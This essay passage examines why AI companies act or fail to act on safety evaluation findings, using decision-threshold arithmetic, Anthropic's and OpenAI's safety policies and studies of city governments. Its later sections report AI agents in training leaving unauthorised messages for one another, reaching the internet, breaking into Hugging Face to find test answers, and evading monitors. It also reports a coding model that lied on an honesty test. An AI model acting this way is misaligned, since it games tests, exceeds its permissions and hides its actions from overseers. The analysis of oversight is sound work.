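Another case at OpenAI gives slightly better grounds for suspecting an asymmetry, because this time the bad news came with numbers. The company's safety researchers and a team at MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The researchers considered prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously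 designed, and the idea lapsed for months.

The colleagues' criticism of the design was reasonable, since lonely or distressed people may use ChatGPT more. To tell whether they also disliked the conclusion, we would need to know how they would have received a study of the same size and design that found heavy users thriving. A company can find this out by showing its reviewers a study's design before its results and asking them to write down how much weight the study deserves.

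## When a believed result is outweighed

An executive can believe every number in an evaluation and still keep the release date, either because she had no time to think about the report or because she thought about it and put another aim first. One way to tell is to ask her a week later what the report found. If she can't remember, other work took her attention. If she answers "14 out of 50" and explains why the launch went ahead, she weighed the result against another aim. A shorter report might have helped in the first case, but in the second it would not have made a delay less harmful to her other aim.

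### Competition for attention

In *Evaluation for Decisions*, a 1988 essay that began as a speech to American evaluators, Weiss wrote that most officials are indifferent to evaluations. They are busy, give reading reports a low priority, and make do with what they already know or hear from people they trust. Weiss gave no figures for how many reports go unread.

Weiss thought evaluators wrote for an imaginary reader, a benevolent despot who hears the results and puts them into practice. The usual advice was to find the key decision-maker, involve them early, keep the report short and recommend something feasible. Weiss thought this worked mainly in small programmes where people's interests did not diverge much. In large ones, many groups bargain over the outcome, and small steps in different offices often add up to a decision before anyone recognises it as one, so the people taking those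 steps don't look for evidence.

An AI launch can develop in the same way. The sales team promises customers a date, the marketing team books an event, and engineers start on the next model. When the evaluator's report reaches the executive eight days before the launch, she can still postpone it, but only by undoing what several departments have done.

Weiss was more hopeful about indirect routes, such as aides, expert commissions, interest groups and the press. An official who reads about an evaluation in a newspaper knows that her opponents have read about it too and that people will ask her about it. An AI evaluator can get attention the same way by publishing, though she may lose the company's goodwill. Weiss also thought a sudden change could be an especially effective warning, so in the invented case, the rise from 3 successes to 14 is probably the best opening for the report.

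The volume of outside evaluations looks manageable for a company. The Belfer Center study's 449 public reports average about 11 a month across all developers, with about five adverse findings among them. The current rate is probably higher, and the count leaves out private and internal tests, but a few employees could still read all the public reports. The person who can change the launch has little attention to spare, because they also have budgets, lawsuits and customers to deal with.

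She can reasonably leave some reports unread. In the earlier example, a fully trusted test was worth 0.065 times the cost of delay, or $650,000 if delay costs $10 million, which easily justifies an hour of her time. At 50 per cent trust, it was worth nothing for the release decision. She can often judge this from who ran the test and what they tested. But someone else should still read the reports she skips, because their results may matter for smaller decisions.

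### When delay becomes more expensive

In that example, the possible loss was $50 million and a delay cost $10 million, so the executive would delay if she put the chance of the loss above 20 per cent. A flag she fully trusted raised her estimate to about 30 per cent, and she delayed.

Now suppose a rival announces a launch for the same month, and she expects a delay to cost $20 million in lost customers and revenue. Her threshold rises to 40 per cent. The same flag raises her estimate to 30 per cent, but she releases the model. She expects a loss of 0.296 × $50 million, or $14.8 million, from releasing it, so she would delay only if that cost less than $14.8 million.

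Stronger evidence could change her mind. Raising her estimate from the initial 5 per cent to 40 per cent would take a result about 12.7 times as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one, and the flag is only 8 times as likely. If a second test with the same error rates also flagged the model, and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, her estimate would rise to 77 per cent and she would delay.

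A result that is too weak to justify a delay may still justify a cheaper precaution. Suppose a filter costs $4 million and would prevent half the loss. It pays for itself if the chance of danger is above 16 per cent. At 30 per cent, it prevents an expected loss of $7.4 million, so the executive should release the model with the filter. An evaluator who recommends only a delay makes it easier for her to reject the finding along with the recommendation.

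Her threshold also depends on whose costs she counts. If $12 million of the $20 million is business that would go to a rival with a similar product, her company loses it but society hardly does. A regulator might count only the other $8 million, which gives a threshold of 16 per cent, and want a delay. If half of the $50 million loss would fall on other people and the company ignores that half, its threshold rises to 80 per cent. The executive and the regulator can therefore disagree about the release even if they accept the same evidence.

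### When a rival would cause the harm anyway

Delay is also less useful if attackers would switch to another company's model, because holding this one back then prevents only part of the harm. If s is the share of the harm that would happen anyway, delay is worthwhile only when p × L × (1 − s) is greater than C, where p is the chance that the model is dangerous, L is the loss and C is the cost of delay.

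If delay again costs $10 million and s is 0.4, the threshold is 10/(50 × 0.6), or 33 per cent. The executive's estimate after the flag is 30 per cent, so she releases.

| Cost of delay | Share of harm that would happen anyway | Threshold for delay | Decision after the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0% | 20% | Delay |
| $10 million | 30% | 29% | Delay |
| $10 million | 40% | 33% | Release |
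| $10 million | 80% | 100% | Release |
| $20 million | 0% | 40% | Release |
| $20 million | 40% | 67% | Release |

The decision changes from delay to release when s, the share of the harm that would happen anyway, passes about 32 per cent. Few people could say with confidence whether that share is 30 or 40 per cent, so an executive who wants to release can easily choose the higher figure. At 80 per cent, she would release the model even if she were certain that it was dangerous. If five companies each assumed that the other four would cause 80 per cent of the harm, no test could persuade any of them to delay.

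The right value of s depends on the danger, so someone who argues that "others will do it anyway" needs to specify what the others will do. If several models can already explain how to make a particular weapon, withholding one more may prevent little. But government testers found that attackers could take over a user's session in ChatGPT Agent. That flaw was in OpenAI's own product, so a rival's launch would not have exposed those users to it.

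It also depends on what rivals decide, and their decisions may depend on hers. Suppose two companies have similar models, and evaluations have raised the same flag about each. If only one company releases its model, the expected harm is $14.8 million. If both release, the second release adds $8.9 million in expected harm, because 40 per cent of the harm from that model would have happened anyway. Delay costs each company $10 million.

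If a company expects the other to release, it will release too, because delay would cost $10 million and prevent only $8.9 million of harm. If it expects the other to wait, it will also wait, because delay would then prevent $14.8 million of harm. If both wait, the total cost is $20 million, compared with $23.7 million of harm if both release. Two well-meaning executives can therefore both release, which is the worse result, because each expects the other to.

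A credible promise to wait would solve that problem, provided both companies count the harm to everyone. If each counts only half of that harm, a company that delays prevents at most $7.4 million of the harm it counts, so each releases whether or not the other waits. An agreement to wait would then need a penalty for breaking it.

### Anthropic's February 2026 policy

Anthropic made the rivalry argument part of its safety framework in February 2026. In its original policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to introducing stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of capability, and to not training or deploying models without adequate safeguards. By default these commitments applied whatever rivals did, which amounts to setting s at zero, but Anthropic had reserved the option of revising key ones if other developers did not keep to similar commitments.

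Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company would do regardless of what others did from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

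The company still promised to delay in two situations, both involving models that could greatly speed up AI research. If it had a clear lead, it would delay for as long as it believed the lead was significant. If it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model had contained the risk of catastrophe, it would delay until it matched their protections. In both situations s is probably small. Anthropic made no promise to delay when rivals were close and at least one was careless, which is where the rivalry argument is strongest. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, and version 3.4 took effect in July.

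In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that had less to do with rivals. The political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. Tests had left the company unsure whether its models had crossed its thresholds. The models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests alone did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

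Yet in May 2025 Anthropic had introduced stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons without being sure that its models required them. It called the burden on its operations reasonable. Anthropic therefore acted on uncertain evidence when the burden was manageable, and withdrew a promise when it expected the burden to be very heavy. The threshold rule predicts this pattern, though the pattern doesn't show that Anthropic estimated the burdens correctly.

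Version 3.0 included some checks on the rivalry argument. If Anthropic relied on it to justify going ahead when the industry-wide risk was high, it had to publish an analysis of its competitors' models and safeguards and describe what it had done to encourage regulation. If the argument played a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, had to approve the risk report. The company therefore had to explain its view of its competitors to people other than the executives who wanted to release the model. But Anthropic would still judge its competitors largely from the outside, and it acknowledged that it would often lack the information to tell which situation it was in.

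### Whether the argument is sound

Some events support the argument. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported that the Defense Department cut its use of Claude, Anthropic's model, and that within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Anthropic's refusal evidently didn't keep AI off those networks. It may still have prevented some harm, because OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. Critics, however, thought OpenAI's agreement left the military a lot of room.

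The refusal also hurt Anthropic less with the public than the company might have feared, as its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the following days. An executive who counts only lost contracts can overestimate how much holding back will hurt the company.

Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the race was the companies' own fault because they had resisted broad regulation for years. If he is right, companies helped create the conditions that raise s and that they now give as a reason for not waiting. Their responsibility would not lower s for an executive deciding on a release this week.

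A company's own behaviour can also affect the race more immediately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), accepts that being ahead helps the company raise safety standards elsewhere but also accelerates the field. If a release makes rivals hurry, delaying it may also prevent some of the harm from their models. In the two-company example, even if the rival currently plans to release, delay would be worthwhile if it had more than about an 8 per cent chance of persuading the rival to wait. But the rival might instead use the pause to win customers, which would raise the cost of waiting above $10 million.

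In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both argued for collective decisions about the pace of AI development. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing down or pausing, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules rather than companies acting alone (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anthropic thought a pause would hold only if the leading developers took part and could show that they had slowed. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that Anthropic really wanted to slow down.

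Both sincere and insincere companies could call for a joint pause and carry on until others agreed, so what a company does alone and to its own disadvantage is better evidence of its motives. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quoted him calling this very substantial in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026) also described a delay to training in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

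*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced the delay without waiting for its rivals to agree, and that its shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's share price is weak evidence about the cost of a delay, particularly for a company that had been listed for less than two weeks. We also learn little from the delay about how Anthropic responds to test results, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted it and that the company wanted better security and alignment before training began.

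Another part of the announcement gives a rough idea of how much rivalry limits what Anthropic will do alone. Amodei proposed a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Nolan reported that Anthropic itself would try a wait of 14 days. That is about a sixth to a quarter of the wait Amodei proposed for everyone, although a first trial might be short for other reasons too.

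### What employees said in 2026

Some AI company employees say their employers believe the warnings but continue anyway. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training methods at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned publicly in September 2026. He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully taken in what was at stake. Anthropic's staff understood the risks, he wrote, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they expected no rival to act as responsibly.

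Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, responded in a personal capacity that developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that more senior employees are more concerned about the risks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

Employees who spoke to Axios in November disagreed with Marks about what senior staff believe. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. If executives have lost touch, stronger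 evidence might change their decisions. If Marks is right, they already believe the evidence, and a change would have to come from lower costs or from rivals.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic also cited a delay that had already happened, saying it had put off pretraining for a recent model to allow for more security.

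The employees have seen models that outsiders have not, so their alarm deserves attention. But most were anonymous, people who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues, and many feared decisions that executives had not yet made. None of them describes a specific evaluation that an executive believed and then overruled. The accounts are better evidence that commercial pressure exists than of how often it decides the outcome.

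### How pressure affects the reading of a result

In practice, wanting to release the model may affect the executive's estimate of the danger, which the numerical example has so far assumed is honest. If delay costs $10 million and no rival would cause the harm, a fully trusted flag means she should delay. If she persuades herself that the test deserves only 75 per cent trust, her estimate falls just below 20 per cent, and she can release the model without admitting that she is taking a risk she considers too high. Her colleagues see what looks like a technical doubt about the test.

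Strict safety commitments can make this temptation stronger. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy and later led the work on replacing it, described enormous pressure under the old rules to declare that the company's models lacked the relevant capabilities. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the same incentive to avoid declaring that a model had passed a threshold, since passing one would require very costly safeguards or even a pause. Ambiguous tests made such a declaration easier to avoid.

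Karnofsky was defending a change he had pushed for, so he had a reason to emphasise the old policy's faults. But his account reflects badly on his employer, which makes it more believable. Outsiders can't check whether the pressure changed any judgement.

Companies can also accept a result but reinterpret the rule it would trigger. In August 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on the MASK honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time on the test. According to Gallagher, xAI said the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding. A test designed for conversation may well suit a coding model poorly, but xAI had just written the rule and could have included that exception before it knew the score.

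OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, caused a similar dispute. OpenAI classed it as highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics said this classification should have triggered safeguards to stop the model from acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was ambiguous and that those safeguards were meant only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. It acknowledged that it had no robust way to test for that ability.

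A company that talks itself into a lower estimate may also make other decisions worse. Take the $4 million filter, which is worth buying if the chance of danger is above 16 per cent. An executive who accepts the 30 per cent estimate, and releases only because delay costs $20 million, will still buy the filter, but one who talks her estimate down to 13 per cent won't. She will also have less reason to watch for attacks after launch or to warn customers.

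Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by loosening the link between the risk estimate and a pause. Anthropic promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the total risk because of competitors' models. Its staff can now report a high risk without automatically stopping the company's work, so they have less reason to report a low one. But a high estimate also puts less pressure on the company to act, whereas the threat of a pause had given it a strong reason to build safeguards in time.

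A company could keep the threat and reduce the temptation by having different people make the two judgements. In the invented case, the security staff could write down their estimate of the danger before learning what a week's delay would cost. The executive could still release the model on Tuesday, but she would have to give the cost as her reason.

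## When no routine or rule turns a finding into action

An executive can believe a finding and still do nothing because acting on it is nobody's job. In the invented case, the executive forwarded the report to two colleagues, and each left it to the other to act. The best measurements of how often organisations fail to act on a finding come from American city governments.

### Seventy-three trials in thirty cities

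Between 2015 and 2019, the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies behavioural science to public services, helped US cities test small changes to their letters, emails and text messages. In one trial, a city sent a simplified letter to some people with unpaid traffic fines and its usual letter to others, then compared how many paid within three months. Across the trials, the changes raised the outcome each city wanted by an average of 1.9 percentage points, from a base of about 15 per cent.

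In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), DellaVigna, Kim and Linos followed up 73 of these randomised trials in 30 cities. Starting in March 2021, they contacted the 67 city departments involved and asked what each was now sending. They counted a change as adopted if the department had used it at any time after the trial. Departments had adopted a tested change from 20 of the 73 trials, or 27 per cent.

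Conditions for adoption were unusually good. City staff had helped design the trials, the changes were cheap, and the cities had dealt with legal and political objections beforehand. Each department received a report of a few pages and a presentation. Some staff still remembered the results years later, and in 14 of 15 cases they remembered them correctly.

Before the results were public, 118 people, mostly researchers and staff of similar units, forecast how often cities had adopted the changes. A brief of the same title by DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024) compares their forecasts with actual adoption.

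| Trials | Number | Forecast adoption | Actual adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 73 | 32% | 27% |
| No effect or a negative one | 16 | 11% | 25% |
| Positive effect, not statistically significant | 24 | 23% | 25% |
| Positive and statistically significant effect | 33 | 47% | 30% |
| Message new to the city | 52 | 30% | 12% |
| Change to a message the city already sent | 21 | 41% | 67% |

The forecasters came close on the overall rate but misjudged what drove it. They expected cities to adopt significant improvements about four times as often as failures, but the real difference was 5 percentage points. They expected existing messages to have an 11-point advantage, but it was 55 points. Government workers predicted 22 points, which was closer than the other forecasters but still too low.

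The size of the effect mattered somewhat more to adoption than its statistical significance. Adoption rose from 17 per cent in the third of trials with the smallest effects to 38 per cent in the third with the largest. That difference could be due to chance, but a study of only 73 trials could also miss a moderate influence. Adoption was also higher in larger cities than in smaller ones (32 per cent against 22) and in departments that still employed someone who had worked on the trial than in those that didn't (33 per cent against 19), but neither difference was statistically significant.

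### Inertia or cost

DellaVigna and colleagues found almost the same gap for digital messages as for paper ones. Emails and texts cost almost nothing to send, so the gap probably isn't due to cities failing to budget for printing and posting a new message after the trial.

Better management in the departments that already sent messages probably doesn't explain the gap. The gap remained when the researchers compared trials within the same city, and it didn't shrink when they controlled for the policy area, the seniority of the staff and the size of the effect. The departments that already sent messages also posted and updated online forms about as often as the same departments in similar cities nearby.

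They concluded that the main cause was organisational inertia, the tendency of an organisation to keep doing what its routines already provide for. A department has to decide whether to send anything before it decides what to write. If it already sends a letter every month, someone has the task of sending it, and changing the wording is easy. If the message was new for the trial, nobody has the task of sending it once the trial ends. The cities that did not adopt new messages generally sent nothing, rather than a different version.

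Evidence still influenced the second decision, which version to adopt. In five of the six trials where the city had tested several versions and adopted one, it chose the version that had worked best.

Inertia can be partly deliberate. The researchers asked city employees about 25 trials in which the department had found a benefit but not acted on it, and what would have helped most to get the changes adopted. They put the same question to 45 officials who had not taken part. Both groups rated having decision-makers make the change a priority above funding, staffing and training, and rated stronger evidence and simple reminders as the least helpful.

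A department head who declines to set up a new mailing for a gain of one or two points may be using her staff's time well. But the cities also dropped two new messages that improved results by more than 20 points, which is harder to defend. Across all the trials, cities got about a third of the improvement they would have had by adopting every effective change.

Some results were useful elsewhere. One department stopped sending text reminders about hearings but began sending similar texts about citations. Counting such cases, and cities that later ran their own trials, the researchers found wider influence in 22 per cent of trials. This influence was more closely related to the size of the effect and did not depend on whether the message already existed. These figures rely on what city staff chose to mention, but they suggest a strong result can influence an organisation even when it doesn't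 adopt the change it tested.

### What carries over to AI companies

The two-part decision probably carries over best to AI companies. OpenAI fixed the security flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, and software companies already have staff who receive reports of such flaws and repair them. A finding that a model encourages emotional dependence may reach a company that has no team for the problem and no test for it, just as there was no test for sycophancy before the GPT-4o launch. Someone must create a process for handling the finding before anyone can choose a repair. If AI companies behave like the cities, the kind of finding will be a better predictor of whether they respond than the strength of the evidence.

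Inertia has a different effect on a launch, however. When nobody in a city department acted, no letter went out and residents missed a modest benefit. An AI company's model ships on the planned date unless someone intervenes, so doing nothing means accepting a risk.

The cities' rate of 27 per cent doesn't apply to AI companies. City departments had no competitors to keep up with, and ignoring a result did little harm. AI companies have far more engineers and can change a product in hours. The cities were also deciding whether to keep an improvement, whereas an AI evaluation often reveals a danger, which people may treat as more urgent.

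### No owner, no threshold, no prescribed response

A company can avoid inventing a process in the last week before a launch if it has already decided who must respond to a finding, what result is too high, and what happens then. It would normally set this out in its safety framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues from the organisation SaferAI examined how far twelve companies had done so. They scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

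Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 51 per cent.

Every company scored below 25 per cent on risk tolerance, which is the greatest risk a company will accept, stated as a probability and a severity. An example is "no more than a 1 per cent chance per year of an attack costing over $100 million". The frameworks instead tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Two managers following a rule against unacceptable risk can therefore disagree about whether 14 successes in 50 tries breaks it.

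Most of the companies also used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including a pause in development. A company that promises only to consider a pause can keep that promise without pausing. Stelling and colleagues often could not tell who made the final decision or who could veto it. Only Anthropic described a position similar to a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on the involvement of internal auditors.

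The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. The scoring also involved judgement. The researchers regard low scores as natural in a young field.

Some vagueness is defensible too. METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about twice its corrected one, so a company that had tied a pause to a fixed number might have paused because of a faulty test. But uncertainty about the right number doesn't justify leaving open who decides. Combining the best practices from the twelve frameworks would give a score of 75 per cent on governance, compared with a median of 20. On risk analysis, where companies have to set the numbers, the same approach would give only 28. Companies could therefore use one another's frameworks to name decision-makers now, even though good thresholds aren't yet available to copy.

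### Deciding before designing the test

DellaVigna and colleagues suggest that trial designers consider obstacles to adoption beforehand and favour changes the organisation is likely to adopt if they work. *Evaluation Cards* similarly asks AI evaluators to state which decision a result should inform. An evaluator who starts with the decision can also work out how large the test needs to be.

Suppose the company in the invented case agrees in advance to add a filter if the trick works more than one time in five. In a test of 50 tries, that means 11 or more successes. If the true success rate is 28 per cent, there is about a 13 per cent chance that the test will produce 10 or fewer successes and the company will wrongly decide not to add the filter. With 200 tries and the same rule, the chance of that mistake is below 1 per cent. Without a rule, neither the evaluator nor the company can tell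 whether 50 tries are enough.

The agreement should also name the person who must act. It might require the head of security to install the filter before release if the test reaches 11 successes, and allow the executive to overrule that only in writing. When the report arrived with 14 successes, the executive would know that the filter was required and who had to install it.

A company that agrees on a rule in advance can choose a limit it expects to meet, or a test that avoids its model's weaknesses. If the rule requires a very burdensome response, staff also have a reason to interpret results so that the rule doesn't apply, as Karnofsky described at Anthropic.

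### OpenAI's response to Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) had all three elements, at least on paper, when the company tested its Astra model in the summer of 2026. The framework set a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. A model also reaches it by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal.

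OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified the safeguards and security controls that a Critical model would need. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership approves or rejects its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

On 7 August, after a few days of results, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended automated monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its models because of the model's hacking abilities.

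OpenAI acted before it was sure. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the stronger evidence it had by 1 September. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In expert-led trials, the model broke out of a protected browser and gained full control of a protected operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

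The company released the model two days later, 27 days after its first announcement. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI planned to extend that access to more defenders later, and warned that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. It had delayed the whole model briefly and restricted its most dangerous abilities for longer, which addressed the danger that the tests had found and was less disruptive than withholding everything.

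It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule exactly. The framework called for a halt to development, and OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of its new controls. OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether those controls were the standard for a Critical model. If they were, the condition for ending the halt was already partly met when the company announced them. The framework also does not define "many" systems or specify how strong the evidence must be. The people applying it still had to use judgement, but the written rule set the question they had to answer and what should follow from the answer.

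### The breach that came first

OpenAI had a rule and acted on it with Astra, but the case may be an imperfect contrast to the vague frameworks because the company already had another reason to slow down. In July, models taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. METR and Redwood Research investigated the breach.

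In its disclosure on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it was already tightening controls, even though this slowed research. Astra had played no part in the breach. In *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, Constantin (2026) counted at least three escapes by OpenAI's test agents in three weeks. In the days before the Astra announcement, an OpenAI employee told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

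Eleven days after that announcement, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the breach and the Astra results together as reasons for the slowdown. Readers can still use the company's posts to separate some of the measures roughly by cause. The table includes reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results.

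| Measure | What OpenAI linked it to |
|---|---|
| Pause on research runs in which leading models could execute code or reach the internet | The breach |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Both, in August; the breach, in September |
| Hold on the largest planned reinforcement learning run, until 28 August | Both |
| Monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, beyond training and tests | The Critical finding |
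| Limited access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities | The Critical finding |

The last two measures are the best evidence that the finding about Astra changed something, because they concern Astra specifically and the breach had taught OpenAI little about that model. The pauses in training are much weaker evidence, because the breach might have caused them even if there had been no Critical threshold.

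The two causes probably also strengthened each other. A model that can attack protected systems is more dangerous in a company that has just failed to contain a weaker one, so the breach gave OpenAI a reason to take the Astra results more seriously. The breach may also have made the announcement easier. Much of the research was already waiting for safer environments, so declaring that Astra might be Critical added less delay than it would have in June.

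OpenAI was also under other pressure to delay. The US government was developing a voluntary review of new models, and a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of the delay. Several senior safety staff had left OpenAI. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that more researchers would have left without a pause.

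OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which created competing pressures. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* described OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to show investors fast growth while reassuring regulators that their models were safe.

Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, but in August the company maintained that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. This might suggest that such incidents don't lead to a pause without a rule requiring one, but Anthropic also had less reason to doubt its containment. Its testers had accidentally given the models internet access, and the models had not broken out of a closed environment.

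In June 2025, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards and more testing as its models approached the lower "High" threshold for biology. No breach had preceded the announcement, which supports the view that thresholds can prompt action by themselves, though these steps were less disruptive than a pause in training.

### A warning sign in May

An OpenAI team noticed two signs of the problem in late May, about six weeks before the breach. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training had started leaving messages for one another in an internal store of software packages on 12 May, although they had no permission to communicate. By 26 May, one had also found a way to reach the internet through the same store.

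On 4 July, heavy use by the agents made the store fail. The next day, security staff opened an incident. They blocked one route of attack, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the store, which also erased the messages. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, and the company resumed its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July, agents had rebuilt the board and regained internet access, and on 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

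The team's informal observation in May went unused in the way an evaluation result can when nobody is responsible for acting on it. OpenAI had a threshold and a chain of decision-makers for a model's measured abilities, but no equally clear process for escalating odd behaviour that someone noticed during training. Not escalating it may have been reasonable at the time, since a company that trains many agents sees a lot of strange behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that some of the signs are clearer in hindsight. By 5 July there was much less excuse, because someone was about to decide whether to restart the tests and the company already had information directly relevant to that decision.

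OpenAI has since set clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. The most serious alerts from automated monitors page staff, who must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Uncertainty now leads to a pause, whereas in the invented case it led to a launch. OpenAI also requires an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a new model behaves as its developers intend and can block its internal use, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026).

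OpenAI estimates that monitoring under these rules adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it covers, and false alarms will stop some useful work. The company calculates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to help its monitors recognise this kind of behaviour. The 30-minute rule also depends on an alert, and OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told it to try.

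## Rules that require a response

OpenAI wrote its new escalation rules for its own staff and can change them at any time. A regulator, a contract or an industry agreement can go further by imposing a duty to respond. Under that duty, each finding goes to a named official, who has until a fixed date to accept it or give reasons for refusing. Someone else then checks what happens next.

In the invented case, the evaluator would send the result to the company's head of security, who would have until the day before launch to reply. She could accept the finding and say which safeguard she would add, or reject it and explain why. If she added a safeguard, the evaluator would rerun the attack and tell the board whether it still worked. The reply has to be due before the decision the finding concerns. A 30-day deadline would be too long here, because the company released the model eight days after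 the report arrived.

A duty to respond in writing directly addresses neglect and missing ownership. The executive's two colleagues could no longer each leave the report to the other. But the duty can't make the head of security believe a test she distrusts, or make a delay less expensive. She can write that few attackers would use the trick, and the model will still ship on Tuesday as planned. Having to write down her reason may stop her from giving a very weak one, since the board will read it.

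Suppose a company receives 100 findings. Nobody with authority looks at 30 of them, and managers consider the other 70 and act on 20. If a duty to respond makes managers consider all 100, and they act on the same share of those they consider, they will act on about 29. The other 71 will still change nothing, but some of those refusals will be sound, so the share of findings properly considered is a better measure of the rule than the share that led to a change.

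### Recommendations that an auditor tracks

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. It can only recommend changes, but federal law requires the head of an agency to tell Congress in writing, within 180 days, what the agency has done about GAO's recommendations. According to its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*, GAO made 1,833 new recommendations that year. It checks on earlier ones at least once a year and posts their status in a public database. It also writes to department heads about the open recommendations it considers most important, and sent 31 such letters in 2025.

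Agencies had implemented 77 per cent of the recommendations GAO had made five years earlier, below GAO's target of 80 per cent. The year before, GAO reported 70 per cent, but at that time it counted after four years instead of five. Both figures seem to describe recommendations from 2020, so the rise probably shows that the same agencies had implemented more of the same recommendations. GAO lengthened the period because its past data showed agencies still making progress in the fifth year. It also thinks the problems it studies have become more complex and more often involve several agencies.

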